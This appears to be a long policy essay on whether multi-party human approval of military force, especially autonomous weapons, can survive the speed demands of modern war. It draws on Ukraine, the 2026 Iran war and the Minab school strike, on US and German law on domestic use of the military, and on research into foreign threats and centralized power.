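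Kasapoğlu nonetheless calls the war a hyperwar, one that favours the side able to process information and strike faster and on a larger scale. Much of his evidence is about scale and price. In May 2026 Russia sent more than 8,000 long-range drones and decoys against Ukrainian cities, about twice as many as a year earlier. Each drone costs $20,000 to $30,000, while the Western missiles that shoot them down cost $450,000 to $3.7 million each. The number of drones strains Ukraine's defences, and would do so even if Russian planners took a week to choose the targets.

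One of Ukraine's greatest successes in the war was also slow. Ukraine had almost no navy left by March 2022, and a Russian blockade threatened the grain exports that its economy relied on. It responded with explosive boats that operators steered by satellite link. By 2026, using missiles as well as boats, Ukraine had destroyed or damaged roughly 30% of the naval force built around Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and Russian warships could no longer move freely. At 30 knots, a boat takes about five hours to get from Odesa to Sevastopol, which is enough time for five officials to meet, debate the attack and vote on it.

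Kasapoğlu gives the operators much of the credit, because they could adapt to changing conditions and Ukraine could field operator-controlled boats sooner than autonomous ones. People stayed in the loop throughout a campaign that changed the course of the war.

Steckler is more convincing on how quickly armies adapt. He says Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve a new unmanned system, and now sometimes takes two weeks. An army that changes its weapons that often can get past a new jammer before the enemy has installed it everywhere. This speed probably helps win campaigns, but it comes from engineers and purchasing officers, and a rule about who approves attacks need not slow them down.

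Delta is Ukrainian software that shows commanders where everyone's drones are and what they can see. CSIS expects the first country to build such software for autonomous warfare to gain an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power. Russian military theorists call Delta a clear Ukrainian advantage. Ukraine still hasn't won the war, but it might have lost without Delta, and a stalemate is an achievement for a country with fewer soldiers and shells than its enemy.

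### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is a better test of whether faster planning wins campaigns. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American planners used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

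American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steckler counts more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure of 5,000 a day is right, planners could have processed all of them in under three days, so planning no longer limited the campaign. The limit was presumably the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting.

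Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but "has neither led to strategic success nor changed the nature of how America fights". He compares the number of targets to the hundreds of thousands of sorties over Vietnam, a famously poor measure of success. In late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers were risking passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

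One war can't establish that faster planning is useless. The strikes may have weakened Iran more than a slower campaign would have, and perhaps no amount of bombing could have achieved what Washington wanted. The war does count against the view that the slower side must lose or give in. Iran almost certainly chose its targets far more slowly than its enemies did, lost its leader on the first day, and was still fighting nine months later. But Iran is large and mountainous, and its enemies had not occupied it. A small country with a hostile army on its border might have collapsed.

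### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. UN-backed experts listed the strike among possible American war crimes (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

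There is strong evidence that outdated intelligence contributed to the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that the targeting data were old. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the school had been on the base, but satellite images showed it had since gained new walls and a separate entrance.

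AI's role is disputed. Officials told the Times that new technology was probably not the cause, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Later reports gave AI a larger role. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that internal Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite imagery and excessive trust in AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its findings.

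The most direct evidence about haste comes from three sources who spoke to CNN. They said that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development software to recheck the old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* carried their account. There were other failures besides haste. An analyst's note about the site went unseen because two computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which drew on the Los Angeles Times. An official quoted by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, said the failures went back years and involved several layers.

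*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI could still have made these older failures worse, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. When software can propose thousands of targets a day, errors that have sat in a database for years reach the bombers sooner and with less scrutiny.

This target didn't require machine speed, because a school doesn't move and the attackers chose the date of the war. If comparing one target with a new satellite photograph takes half an hour, seven analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in two working weeks. Three approvers who read the same old database entry would probably have let the strike go ahead. A rule that made an approval invalid without a recent photograph would have been much more likely to stop it.

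### Skill, data and judgment

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than what it owns. By 1918 firepower had become so deadly that troops in the open could not survive, and armies learned to cope by hiding, spreading out, moving in small groups under covering fire, and defending in depth with reserves. Biddle called these methods the modern system. He tested his argument on battles from the German spring offensive of 1918 to the Gulf War of 1991, and on statistics from many other wars. In his account, new weapons devastate armies that haven't mastered the modern system but do much less damage to those that have.

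The war in Ukraine fits Biddle's argument fairly well. Both armies have learned to move in small, scattered groups, and camouflage protects many targets from software as it once protected them from artillery observers. If Biddle is right, faster targeting will bring quick victories mainly against enemies who are bad at hiding.

In "Prediction and Judgment" (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Prediction here includes filling in missing facts, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. When something becomes cheap, the things people use with it become more valuable. For prediction, those things are data and judgment. By judgment they mean knowing what one wants and how much each possible outcome matters.

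A little algebra separates prediction from judgment. Suppose software estimates a probability p that a target is hostile. Let B be the benefit of hitting a hostile target and C the harm of hitting an innocent one. If holding fire counts as zero, attacking is worthwhile only when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C).

If hitting an innocent target would be nine times as bad as hitting a hostile one would be good, the attacker should be more than 90% sure that the target is hostile. If it would be 99 times as bad, the attacker should be more than 99% sure. Better software gives a better estimate of the probability that the target is hostile, but people have to decide how good or bad each outcome would be, and a general, a judge and a legislator may well disagree.

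Goldfarb and Lindsay think full automation works when the data are good and the judgment is simple, as with a missile flying at a warship in open sea. They call automation premature when people agree on what they want but the data are poor. The Minab strike was such a case, to the extent that software drove it, if outdated intelligence was the cause, as American inquiries are reported to have found. In their view, when the aims are hard to settle, people have to work with the machine if the data are good and should make the decision themselves if the data are poor. The decision to go to war, or to send armed drones into one's own capital, depends mostly on judgment, so faster prediction does little to speed it up.

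### What a true swarm might change

Advocates of automation can fairly reply that nobody has seen a fully automated force fight a war, so the record can't disprove the claim that such a force would win. In Ukraine and Iran, people flew most of the drones and aircraft and chose most of the targets. Biddle studied armies of soldiers, and Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote when AI was far weaker than it is now.

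The most predictable effect of autonomy would be that an army could launch more drones with the same number of people. If the four people who now launch one FPV drone could launch 40 together, the army could send 40 times as many, until it ran out of drones. Kasapoğlu discusses this kind of arithmetic using Lanchester's laws, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916. The best-known version assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit. A force's strength is then the rate at which each unit destroys enemies, multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force with ten times as many drones could therefore match an enemy whose drones each destroyed targets 100 times as fast.

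Lanchester's laws leave out terrain, hiding and supply, so they don't predict real battles well. But they suggest that autonomy would help mainly by letting a few people send many drones, and less by saving the seconds each decision takes. A military would keep most of this advantage if people had to approve each operation, but would lose most of it if they had to approve each shot.

A swarm could also undermine Biddle's modern system. Soldiers can survive by hiding because the enemy can't look everywhere at once. If thousands of cheap drones could search every cellar and treeline at the same time and attack whatever they found, hiding would offer much less protection, and fronts might start to move again. The drones would have to get much better at seeing through camouflage, and something would have to hold the captured ground. Ukrainian units reportedly took a Russian position in April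 2026 using only aerial and ground drones, so holding ground may not always require soldiers. The defender could also have swarms, and the result might be another stalemate involving fewer people.

Speed would matter most in a surprise attack that ended the war before the victim could respond. The attacker could collect any number of approvals beforehand, so the rule would hinder it little, apart from some loss of secrecy. The defender would depend on interceptors already authorized to fire, and on having enough forces left to strike back once its approvers had met. The opening day in Iran was an attempt at something like this, aimed at 1,000 targets and the head of state, but it didn't end the war. A swarm of a million drones might do better. Nobody has good evidence on whether such an attack could work, and a government may reasonably worry about one without assuming it will happen.

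### Where the delay lies

Human approval causes delay, sometimes a lot of it. American pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An hour is long enough to lose almost any moving target. The longer waits in Afghanistan came from stricter rules on commanders rather than slower thinking. A government can loosen such rules without reducing the number of approvers.

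Approval also adds less delay when it overlaps with other work. An FPV drone takes six minutes to fly 10 km at 100 km an hour. If approvers take a minute before launch, removing that step shortens the attack from seven minutes to six. If they confer while the drone is in flight, they add no delay, provided the link holds long enough to call the drone off.

Larger campaigns need more staff for this, but not an impossible number. If three people had each spent half an hour on every target in Iran, at 340 targets a day, the work would have taken 64 people on eight-hour shifts, and the American military could find that many. When Iran shot down an F-15E in April, the rescue of its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. CSIS takes the rescue as a reason to send robots to the front in place of people, but remotely controlled robots can already fill that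 role while people still make the decisions.

Most military delay comes from causes other than approving attacks. Human oversight of missions is one of eight things that Steckler lists as slowing the adoption of military AI. The others are technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing and the work of fitting new systems into existing units. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, and the first arrived 15 months later. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat.

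Faulty intelligence caused the worst failure in Minab, and checking it properly would have slowed the strike. Politics has been the slowest part of the Iran war. American planners could choose targets in minutes, but nine months of strikes had not produced a settlement or made the Strait of Hormuz safe for tankers.

Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent such as China to remove many of the peacetime obstacles, because governments would spend freely and shorten their reviews. Human approval would then account for a larger share of the remaining delay. He doesn't expect commanders to lose their authority over the use of force soon, but he thinks a war much larger and faster than any so far could change that. Even in such a war, crews would need hours to move, fuel and load most of their weapons, and approvers could decide on the operation during those hours.

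## Separate rules for force at home and force abroad

Speed is mostly needed against an enemy's weapons, whereas the vetoes are meant to restrain a leader at home. A state could therefore require many approvals to use force against people at home and few to use it against a foreign enemy. Police can usually contain a riot for a few hours while approvers meet, and no honest government needs to arrest a parliament before the approvers have been consulted.

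The difficulty with separate rules is that someone has to classify each event as domestic or foreign, sometimes within minutes. A leader who wants to avoid the stricter rule will want to control that decision.

### Forethought's hard line

Forethought tentatively suggests a "hard line" against AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Fully autonomous weapons could fight in foreign countries, but at home they could attack only foreign invaders and AI systems. If people rebelled, only the human army would deal with them. This is stricter than requiring several approvals, because no number of approvers could send autonomous weapons against citizens. A leader who wanted to crush the public would therefore still need soldiers willing to do it.

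Forethought warns that the rule could have "dangerous edge cases" and wants many independent teams to test military AI in a very wide range of scenarios before deployment. It doesn't list them, but some are easy to find. If the rule were only part of an AI system's training, the weapon might have to tell citizens from invaders. A camera can recognise a uniform or a rifle but not a person's nationality. An enemy could dress its soldiers as civilians, and a leader could tell the weapons that everyone in a city square was a foreign agent. The exception for AI systems may also be too narrow, since a human-piloted drone is arguably neither an AI system nor an invader.

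A workable rule would have to depend on facts that a machine or an outsider can check, such as where the weapon is, whether its target is a person or an object, and whether the required people have signed a declaration of invasion.

### Soldiers in American cities

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the US Army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Congress later extended the act to the other services. It doesn't cover units of the National Guard, the states' part-time military, when they serve under their governors.

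The main exception is the Insurrection Act. A president can use it when a state asks for help against an insurrection. But Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*, an analysis of a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, explains that a president can also act without a request, for example when "unlawful obstructions" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president must order the crowd to disperse but needs no approval from Congress, a judge or a governor, so a president willing to call a protest an obstruction can act alone.

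In 2025 President Trump relied on a different law. It lets a president take control of a state's National Guard when there is a foreign invasion or a rebellion, when there is a danger of either, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. Trump used it to send Guard troops to Los Angeles in June, during protests against immigration arrests, and tried to send them to Chicago in October. A federal judge blocked the Chicago deployment on October 9. On December 23 the Supreme Court voted six to three to leave that order in force, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025).

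The Supreme Court majority read "regular forces" as the professional military, so Trump could call up the Guard only if the professional military was not enough. Five justices added that the statute probably applies only where the professional military could legally enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act generally prohibits. The ruling was preliminary, but Trump then said he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

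The Los Angeles case took much longer. A federal appeals court let the deployment continue in June 2025. In October 2026 it ruled two to one against Trump, in a case involving 4,000 troops (*Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump's National Guard Deployment to LA Was Unlawful*, 2026). The court held that calling the protests a rebellion was not "a colorable assessment within a 'range of honest judgment'" (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, 2026). Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, stresses that the ruling lets courts review such claims with only limited deference to the president. But the troops had left months before the ruling. If a president had sent armed drones to clear the streets, a ruling sixteen months later would have come far too late to stop them.

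Neither ruling settles how courts would treat the Insurrection Act. Braver (2026) argues in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that judges deciding how far to defer to a president must consider how the statute developed. In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, McCord (2026) calls the existing laws outdated and open to abuse, and proposes a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review.

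The Washington Times (2025) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome of the Chicago case but not with all of the reasoning, worried that the ruling would encourage presidents to use the professional military instead of the Guard. The administration's own lawyers had given the court a good reason to avoid that. They said the standing military's main function is to "win wars by deploying lethal force against foreign enemies" and that the Guard is better suited to American streets. Their argument applies even more strongly to attack drones.

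### Germany's stricter default

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the armed forces to act for purposes other than defence only where it expressly says so. The government may use them against organised, armed insurgents if the police can't cope, but must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. The armed forces may also help in natural disasters and especially grave accidents. For force abroad, Germany's deployment law requires the Bundestag's consent.

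After the September 11 attacks, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in 2006. It held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would violate the passengers' human dignity, and that the Basic Law did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief.

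In 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the armed forces could use military weapons inside the country in a catastrophe, but said that danger from a crowd of demonstrators did not qualify as one. It also held that when a disaster threatens more than one of Germany's states, the whole cabinet must decide, even in an emergency. An airliner can cross Germany in about an hour, so the court in effect accepted that the decision might come too late.

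Drones are an easier case because they have no passengers. In February 2026 the Bundestag gave the armed forces broader powers to shoot them down (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026). The government's bill permits armed force against drones to prevent an especially grave accident (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2025). It also changes who decides when a single state asks for help. Previously the defence minister decided in consultation with the interior ministry. To speed up the decision, the defence ministry can now delegate it to an official and only has to inform the interior ministry. The state still has to ask, so two bodies remain involved.

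In an accompanying letter, the German government argued that drones presumably steered in part by foreign states were appearing almost daily, and that the police lacked the technology to stop them all. The Left party objected that the law exceeded the constitutional limits on using troops at home, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). The party also cited a police union's complaint that the law would bring soldiers into situations that were clearly the police's responsibility. The law covers force only against drones, not people, but it shows how the need for speed can reduce the number of people involved in a decision about force at home.

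### Drones launched from inside the country

On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The lorries' roofs opened by remote control, and pilots controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks. One of the bases was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those.

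If Russia had classified attacks by where they began, this attack would have counted as domestic, and using force against it would have required many approvals. A drone flying at 100 km/h from a lorry 5 km away arrives in three minutes, so only the guards at the base could have classified it in time. They didn't need to know who had sent it, because a drone diving at a parked bomber is dangerous whether its pilot is in Kyiv or Moscow.

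The exemption could therefore cover any uncrewed object heading for a protected site, wherever it took off. It should not cover the lorries, because they had drivers, who reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. Police could stop the lorries, and any force against the drivers would still fall under the domestic rule.

Airports have a similar problem. On August 4, 2026, a drone carrying explosives came down near a Ukrainian cargo aircraft at Leipzig/Halle airport but failed to explode. The next day the German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, called it a hybrid attack but could not say who was behind it (ntv, *Dobrindt nennt Leipziger Drohnen-Vorfall "hybrides Anschlagsszenario"*, 2026). The government did not blame Russia until September 1, after an investigation of nearly a month, and Russia denied responsibility (Höller, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone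 attack with explosives*, 2026). The attribution came soon enough for the diplomatic response, which included closing a Russian consulate, but far too late to help decide whether to shoot the drone down.

German law makes some powers depend on who sent the drone. According to the Bundeswehr's *Rechtslage Inland* (2026), national defence covers resisting any military threat, at home or abroad, including a foreign military drone in German airspace. A drone of unknown origin is normally a police matter, and the armed forces can help if a German state asks. The new law requires the federal police to alert the armed forces immediately to signs of a military attack, but there may be no such signs. Leaving everything to the police may not work. An expert quoted in Volmer's *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?* (2026) said that drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't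 stop, would overwhelm the police.

A standing authorization could let whichever force guards an airport intercept drones without first establishing who sent them. The approvers would still need to control the zone where the authorization applies. If a leader could extend that zone over the city centre, the same interceptors could bring down journalists' camera drones during a protest.

### Hidden soldiers, rebels and disputed land

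Exempting drone interception from the approval requirement doesn't help when the attackers are people. In February 2014 soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. President Vladimir Putin called them local self-defence groups and admitted only in April that Russian soldiers had taken part. Intelligence services usually determine whether attackers are foreign or domestic, and proof can take weeks. A leader can make a false claim much faster. In March 2011 Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, blamed protests on a foreign conspiracy in a single speech.

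Approvers could partly avoid this problem by considering what the attackers do instead of whom they work for. A military response is warranted if people surround army bases with armoured vehicles, whatever their nationality. Soldiers could respond immediately, while autonomous weapons that target people stayed locked until the approvers confirmed an invasion. This would weaken the defence against a covert invasion, but a leader could not unlock the weapons merely by calling protesters foreign agents.

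In a civil war, the bodies that should classify the event may be divided or unable to meet. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, Congress did not meet until July, and President Abraham Lincoln called up troops and declared a blockade without waiting for it. Under Forethought's rule, the human army would fight the rebels. If the rebels had captured autonomous weapons, the government's machines could attack those weapons but not the people who controlled them. That might help the rebels win, especially if they ignored the rule themselves. But this disadvantage is hard to avoid, because a leader planning a coup could also call the opposition rebels.

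Disputed territory causes less time pressure because a legislature can draw the map months before any fighting, but the map may still give strange results. Ukraine regards Donetsk as its own territory and many people there as its citizens, including some who fight for Russia. A hard line that followed Ukraine's legal borders could protect those fighters from Ukraine's autonomous weapons. Ukraine could use the front line as the boundary instead, but the front moves, so commanders would have to update the map, perhaps every day. A commander who can update the map alone could also redraw it to put a rebellious city outside the protected area.

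### When a leader declares an invasion

A leader may also skip the investigation and announce that the country is under invasion. In April 2025 Trump signed an order on sealing the southern US border and "repelling invasions". *posse comitatus*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Cushing and Masnick, describes how the administration then declared large "national defense areas" around military bases, some reaching the Mexican border. Soldiers could arrest people who entered these areas. In September 2026 a Justice Department memo argued that military arrests of migrants were legal. These events show how quickly a president can put ordinary land under military rules, though they are not comparable to a coup.

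In such a case, the president classifies the event first and can do so in a day. A court may disagree, but courts vary widely in how quickly they act. A judge stopped the Chicago deployment within about a week, while the appeals court took sixteen months to rule on the one in Los Angeles. It is also unclear how closely judges would examine a claim of invasion. In 1827, in a case from the War of 1812, the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency such as an invasion exists. The Los Angeles ruling gives courts a way to reject a claim that no honest person could believe, but the claim it rejected was of rebellion, not invasion.

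The rule could treat every event inside the country as domestic until several approvers have confirmed an invasion. Air defences and soldiers would keep working while the approvers decided. If a foreign army had crossed the border, the approvers should have little trouble confirming it.

### Weapons that come home

Even if people classified every event correctly, a few officials could still order home the thousands of weapons that the state lets them use abroad. In 1936 General Francisco Franco brought Spain's colonial army from Morocco to fight the government in Madrid, at first largely in German and Italian aircraft. Obedient drones would not respond to the kind of appeal that helped end a French revolt in 1961. In April of that year, French generals seized Algiers, and the government feared that they would send paratroopers to Paris. President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops by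 radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

A strict rule at home is not enough if the weapons covered by the looser rule abroad also work at home. The main safeguards are to lock weapons by location, to keep forces for home and abroad physically separate, or to require several people to decide that an invasion is under way.

A location lock would make a weapon check its position before arming. Inside the country's borders, the weapon would stay locked unless several approvers had signed. Simple versions already exist in civilian drones. For years, the Chinese manufacturer DJI blocked its drones from taking off near many airports, though some users found ways around the restriction. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings.

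OpenAI has accepted a different kind of limit in its agreement with the Pentagon. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, the company's models may run in the cloud but not on battlefield devices. OpenAI's national security chief said that autonomous systems need to run models on the device. But the restriction doesn't control where the models' instructions take effect. A data centre in Virginia could send instructions to drones over Tehran or Chicago, as long as the link held.

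A location lock also needs a position that nobody can fake. An enemy could send false satellite-navigation signals so that weapons abroad registered a position at home and locked. Plotters could make weapons at home register a position abroad and stay unlocked, and in the United States the military operates GPS. Inertial navigation, which estimates position from the weapon's own movements, doesn't need outside signals, but even good aircraft systems drift by roughly 2 km an hour, or about 20 km in ten hours. With that much error, a weapon could still distinguish Iran from Ohio, but not one side of the Ukrainian front from the other. The cheap sensors in small drones drift far faster.

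The harder problem is that a location lock, like the locks on interceptors, has to withstand the government's own engineers. Nobody has demonstrated a lock that can survive months of their attempts to bypass it across a large force. Inspectors would also need to confirm that thousands of weapons in service still ran the approved software. Cryptographic checks can partly confirm this, but only if the inspectors can trust the hardware that performs them.

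Keeping the forces apart needs no new technology. A state could base its autonomous attack weapons overseas or at sea, and give the forces that operate at home only interceptors and weapons with human pilots. This would be a form of coup-proofing, which means arranging forces so that no part of them can easily seize power. Shipping the weapons home by container ship from the Persian Gulf to the American east coast would take about three weeks, and people would have to load, sail and unload the ship, which leaves time for people to notice and refuse. Long-range aircraft and missiles could return much faster, so they would need other controls.

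Distance is more useful to the United States than to Poland, which would expect to fight on or near its own territory. The domestic force also has to be able to resist the force returning from abroad. American governors command National Guard troops who might help with this, and the 2025 Supreme Court ruling makes it somewhat harder for a president to take control of those troops. But a president could still try under the Insurrection Act.

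Germany already requires several approvals for the classification itself. Declaring a state of defence requires a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag that includes most of its members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. If the Bundestag can't meet in time, a joint committee of 48 members from both chambers can decide by a two-thirds majority. If an armed attack has begun and the authorities can't decide immediately, the declaration automatically takes effect from the moment the attack began. The federal president announces that moment as soon as circumstances permit.

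Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how well this would work. The automatic provision protects the country if an attack prevents parliament from meeting, but a plotter could exploit it by staging an attack and keeping parliament from meeting. A safer version for automated weapons would automatically release only defences against other machines and require a vote to unlock attacks on people. A leader who controlled both chambers could still win that vote, and the lock enforcing it would be as vulnerable to tampering as a location lock.

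## Whether foreign threats concentrate control of force

A legislature frightened by a foreign threat can repeal a rule that requires several people to approve the use of force, and the public may be frightened enough to ask for the repeal. If foreign threats usually leave fewer people in control of force, a state is most likely to drop the rule in the years when it is buying the most automated weapons.

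### Lasswell's garrison state

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described the most pessimistic version of this idea. In a garrison state, soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence", replace businessmen as the most powerful group in society. Lasswell presented this future as probable but not inevitable.

In his account, once aircraft can attack cities, civilians share the soldiers' danger and the whole country becomes part of the war effort. Rulers start to judge every social change by what it adds to fighting power. Officers learn to manage factories, staff and public opinion, which equips them to run a country as well as an army. Great powers had given soldiers wide authority in earlier emergencies, but only temporarily. In a garrison state, soldiers would keep that authority, and people would come to accept it.

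Lasswell listed signs to look for. Plebiscites would replace elections, and any surviving assembly would meet briefly each year to approve what the leadership had decided. Rival parties would disappear. Everyone would have a duty to work, and incomes would become somewhat more equal to keep up morale. A few people would come to hold authority at each level of government. The rulers would use war scares to keep people willing to go without consumer goods. Scares lose their effect if nothing happens, so the rulers would sometimes want real bloodshed.

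When Lasswell returned to the idea in 1962, he described a move towards dominance by the military and the police together. This is closer to the danger that multi-party authorization is meant to prevent, because police use force within their own country.

North Korea fits much of the 1941 description of a garrison state, although a party and a family run it. The large democracies do not fit it, and none of them abolished its legislature during four decades of Cold War, so a long foreign threat is not enough to produce a garrison state.

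### War and the making of states

In a 1906 lecture, the German historian Otto Hintze linked countries' constitutions to the danger on their borders. Prussia had strong neighbours and few natural defences, so its rulers built a standing army and a bureaucracy to raise money for it, and pushed aside the assemblies that had once controlled taxes. England could rely largely on its navy, and its parliament survived. The two countries differed partly because a king can use an army against his own towns much more easily than he can use a fleet.

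The American sociologist Charles Tilly famously wrote that war made the state and the state made war. But in his account, war also gave leverage to those who had the men, money and supplies that rulers needed. They could demand something in return, such as a say over taxes. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes the logic of this tradition as a kind of contract, in which rulers and society pool resources for protection against a common enemy. Society gets better terms when the ruler needs its help more.

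In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that government grows in an emergency and then shrinks, but never to its former size. The United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the Second World War and still does. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declared national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress then passed a law to limit such declarations, but Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

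Higgs's claim is stronger for the government's legal powers than for its size. US federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to over 40% during the Second World War, then fell to about 12% by 1948. Price controls and rationing also ended soon after the war. If approval rules were also only partly restored, a government that suspended a rule requiring four of five people to approve the use of force might require only three after the war, with a new list of exceptions.

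### What studies of many countries find

The political scientist Douglas Gibler has tested across many countries whether threats centralize power. *Outside-In* (Gibler 2010) proposed that a serious threat gives the opposition strong reasons to support the leader, even in non-democracies, and that the leader then uses this support to reduce the number of institutions that can veto the leader's actions. This is almost exactly what advocates of a distributed veto should fear, because a threat could leave the rule with too few defenders even if the rule were still practical.

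Threats to territory seem to matter most. In *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war*, Gibler and Miller (2014) argue that governments respond to such threats by recruiting more soldiers, and that the public mostly pays for them willingly. In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler argue that even threats that haven't led to fighting concentrate authority in the executive and help it keep a large land army. The stronger executive and the army together weaken democratic institutions, and some democracies collapse. Prussia followed a similar path in Hintze's account.

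Researchers measure both threat and centralization with indices, so the effects are hard to express in everyday terms. Related work on repression gives some idea of their relative size. Across more than 5,000 country-years, governments repressed their people more when external threats were higher. Threats also made states more capable, and more capable states repressed less, but this indirect effect offset only about 7% of the direct one.

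Cause and effect are hard to separate here. Leaders who have already sidelined their opponents may pick more fights over borders, and democracies may be better at settling them. There are also clear exceptions. South Korea and Taiwan both became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s while hostile neighbours still claimed their territory. In July 2025, during a war for Ukraine's survival, its president signed a law weakening two anti-corruption agencies, and protests forced him to reverse it within about ten days. The studies support the view that foreign threats tend to concentrate control of force, and a state that wants to keep its vetoes should plan for this. They don't support premise 5's stronger claim that such a state will always abandon its approval rule.

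### Why the United States kept its civilian institutions

Governments facing war usually tax more, draft soldiers, control industry and discourage dissent, according to *In the shadow of the garrison state* by Aaron Friedberg, a professor at Princeton. The Cold War United States is the best-known exception. Friedberg argues that it didn't go as far as it might have because Americans distrusted state power, their constitution divided authority and so kept the central government weak, and groups that would have had to pay, such as taxpayers and businesses, resisted.

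As a result, Congress never enacted the military training that President Truman wanted for all young men, and the government bought most of its weapons from private firms and never planned the whole economy around defence. Military spending peaked at about 14% of national output in 1953 and was less than half that for most of the 1980s. The restraint was far from complete, since men were still subject to the draft until 1973. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg's view with the common academic view that the country did become a garrison state. It cites the historian Michael Hogan as an influential proponent of that view, though even Hogan thought the outcome could have been much worse.

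Friedberg concludes that this apparent weakness was a strength, because it helped the United States outlast a far more centralized rival. That is useful evidence that a state with many vetoes need not lose. But the Cold War lasted more than forty years and the two main rivals never fought each other directly, so we can learn little from it about a war that machines might decide in a week.

Geography could also explain the same outcome. In a review of the book, Domin (2002) notes that the United States had faced little military threat and had a favourable location. Gibler's theory would also predict limited centralization there, because the Soviet Union threatened American cities but did not threaten to take American land. If safe borders partly produce distrust of the state, Poland or Taiwan can't simply copy that distrust.

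### Obedient generals and powerful presidents

Michael Desch, another American political scientist, argued in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) that, contrary to Lasswell's prediction, foreign threats usually make soldiers more obedient to civilians. A threat abroad keeps officers' attention on the enemy, unites civilian politicians and brings leaders with experience of defence into office. Desch therefore expected civilian control to be strongest when a country has dangerous enemies abroad and few at home, and weakest when the reverse is true.

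South America fits Desch's argument well. The armies that seized power in Brazil, Argentina and Chile in the 1960s and 1970s were preoccupied with enemies at home. Pakistan is harder to explain. Its army has often ruled despite a powerful enemy next door, although the country has also had serious internal conflicts. On the whole, Desch's account seems to fit the history of the great powers better than Lasswell's.

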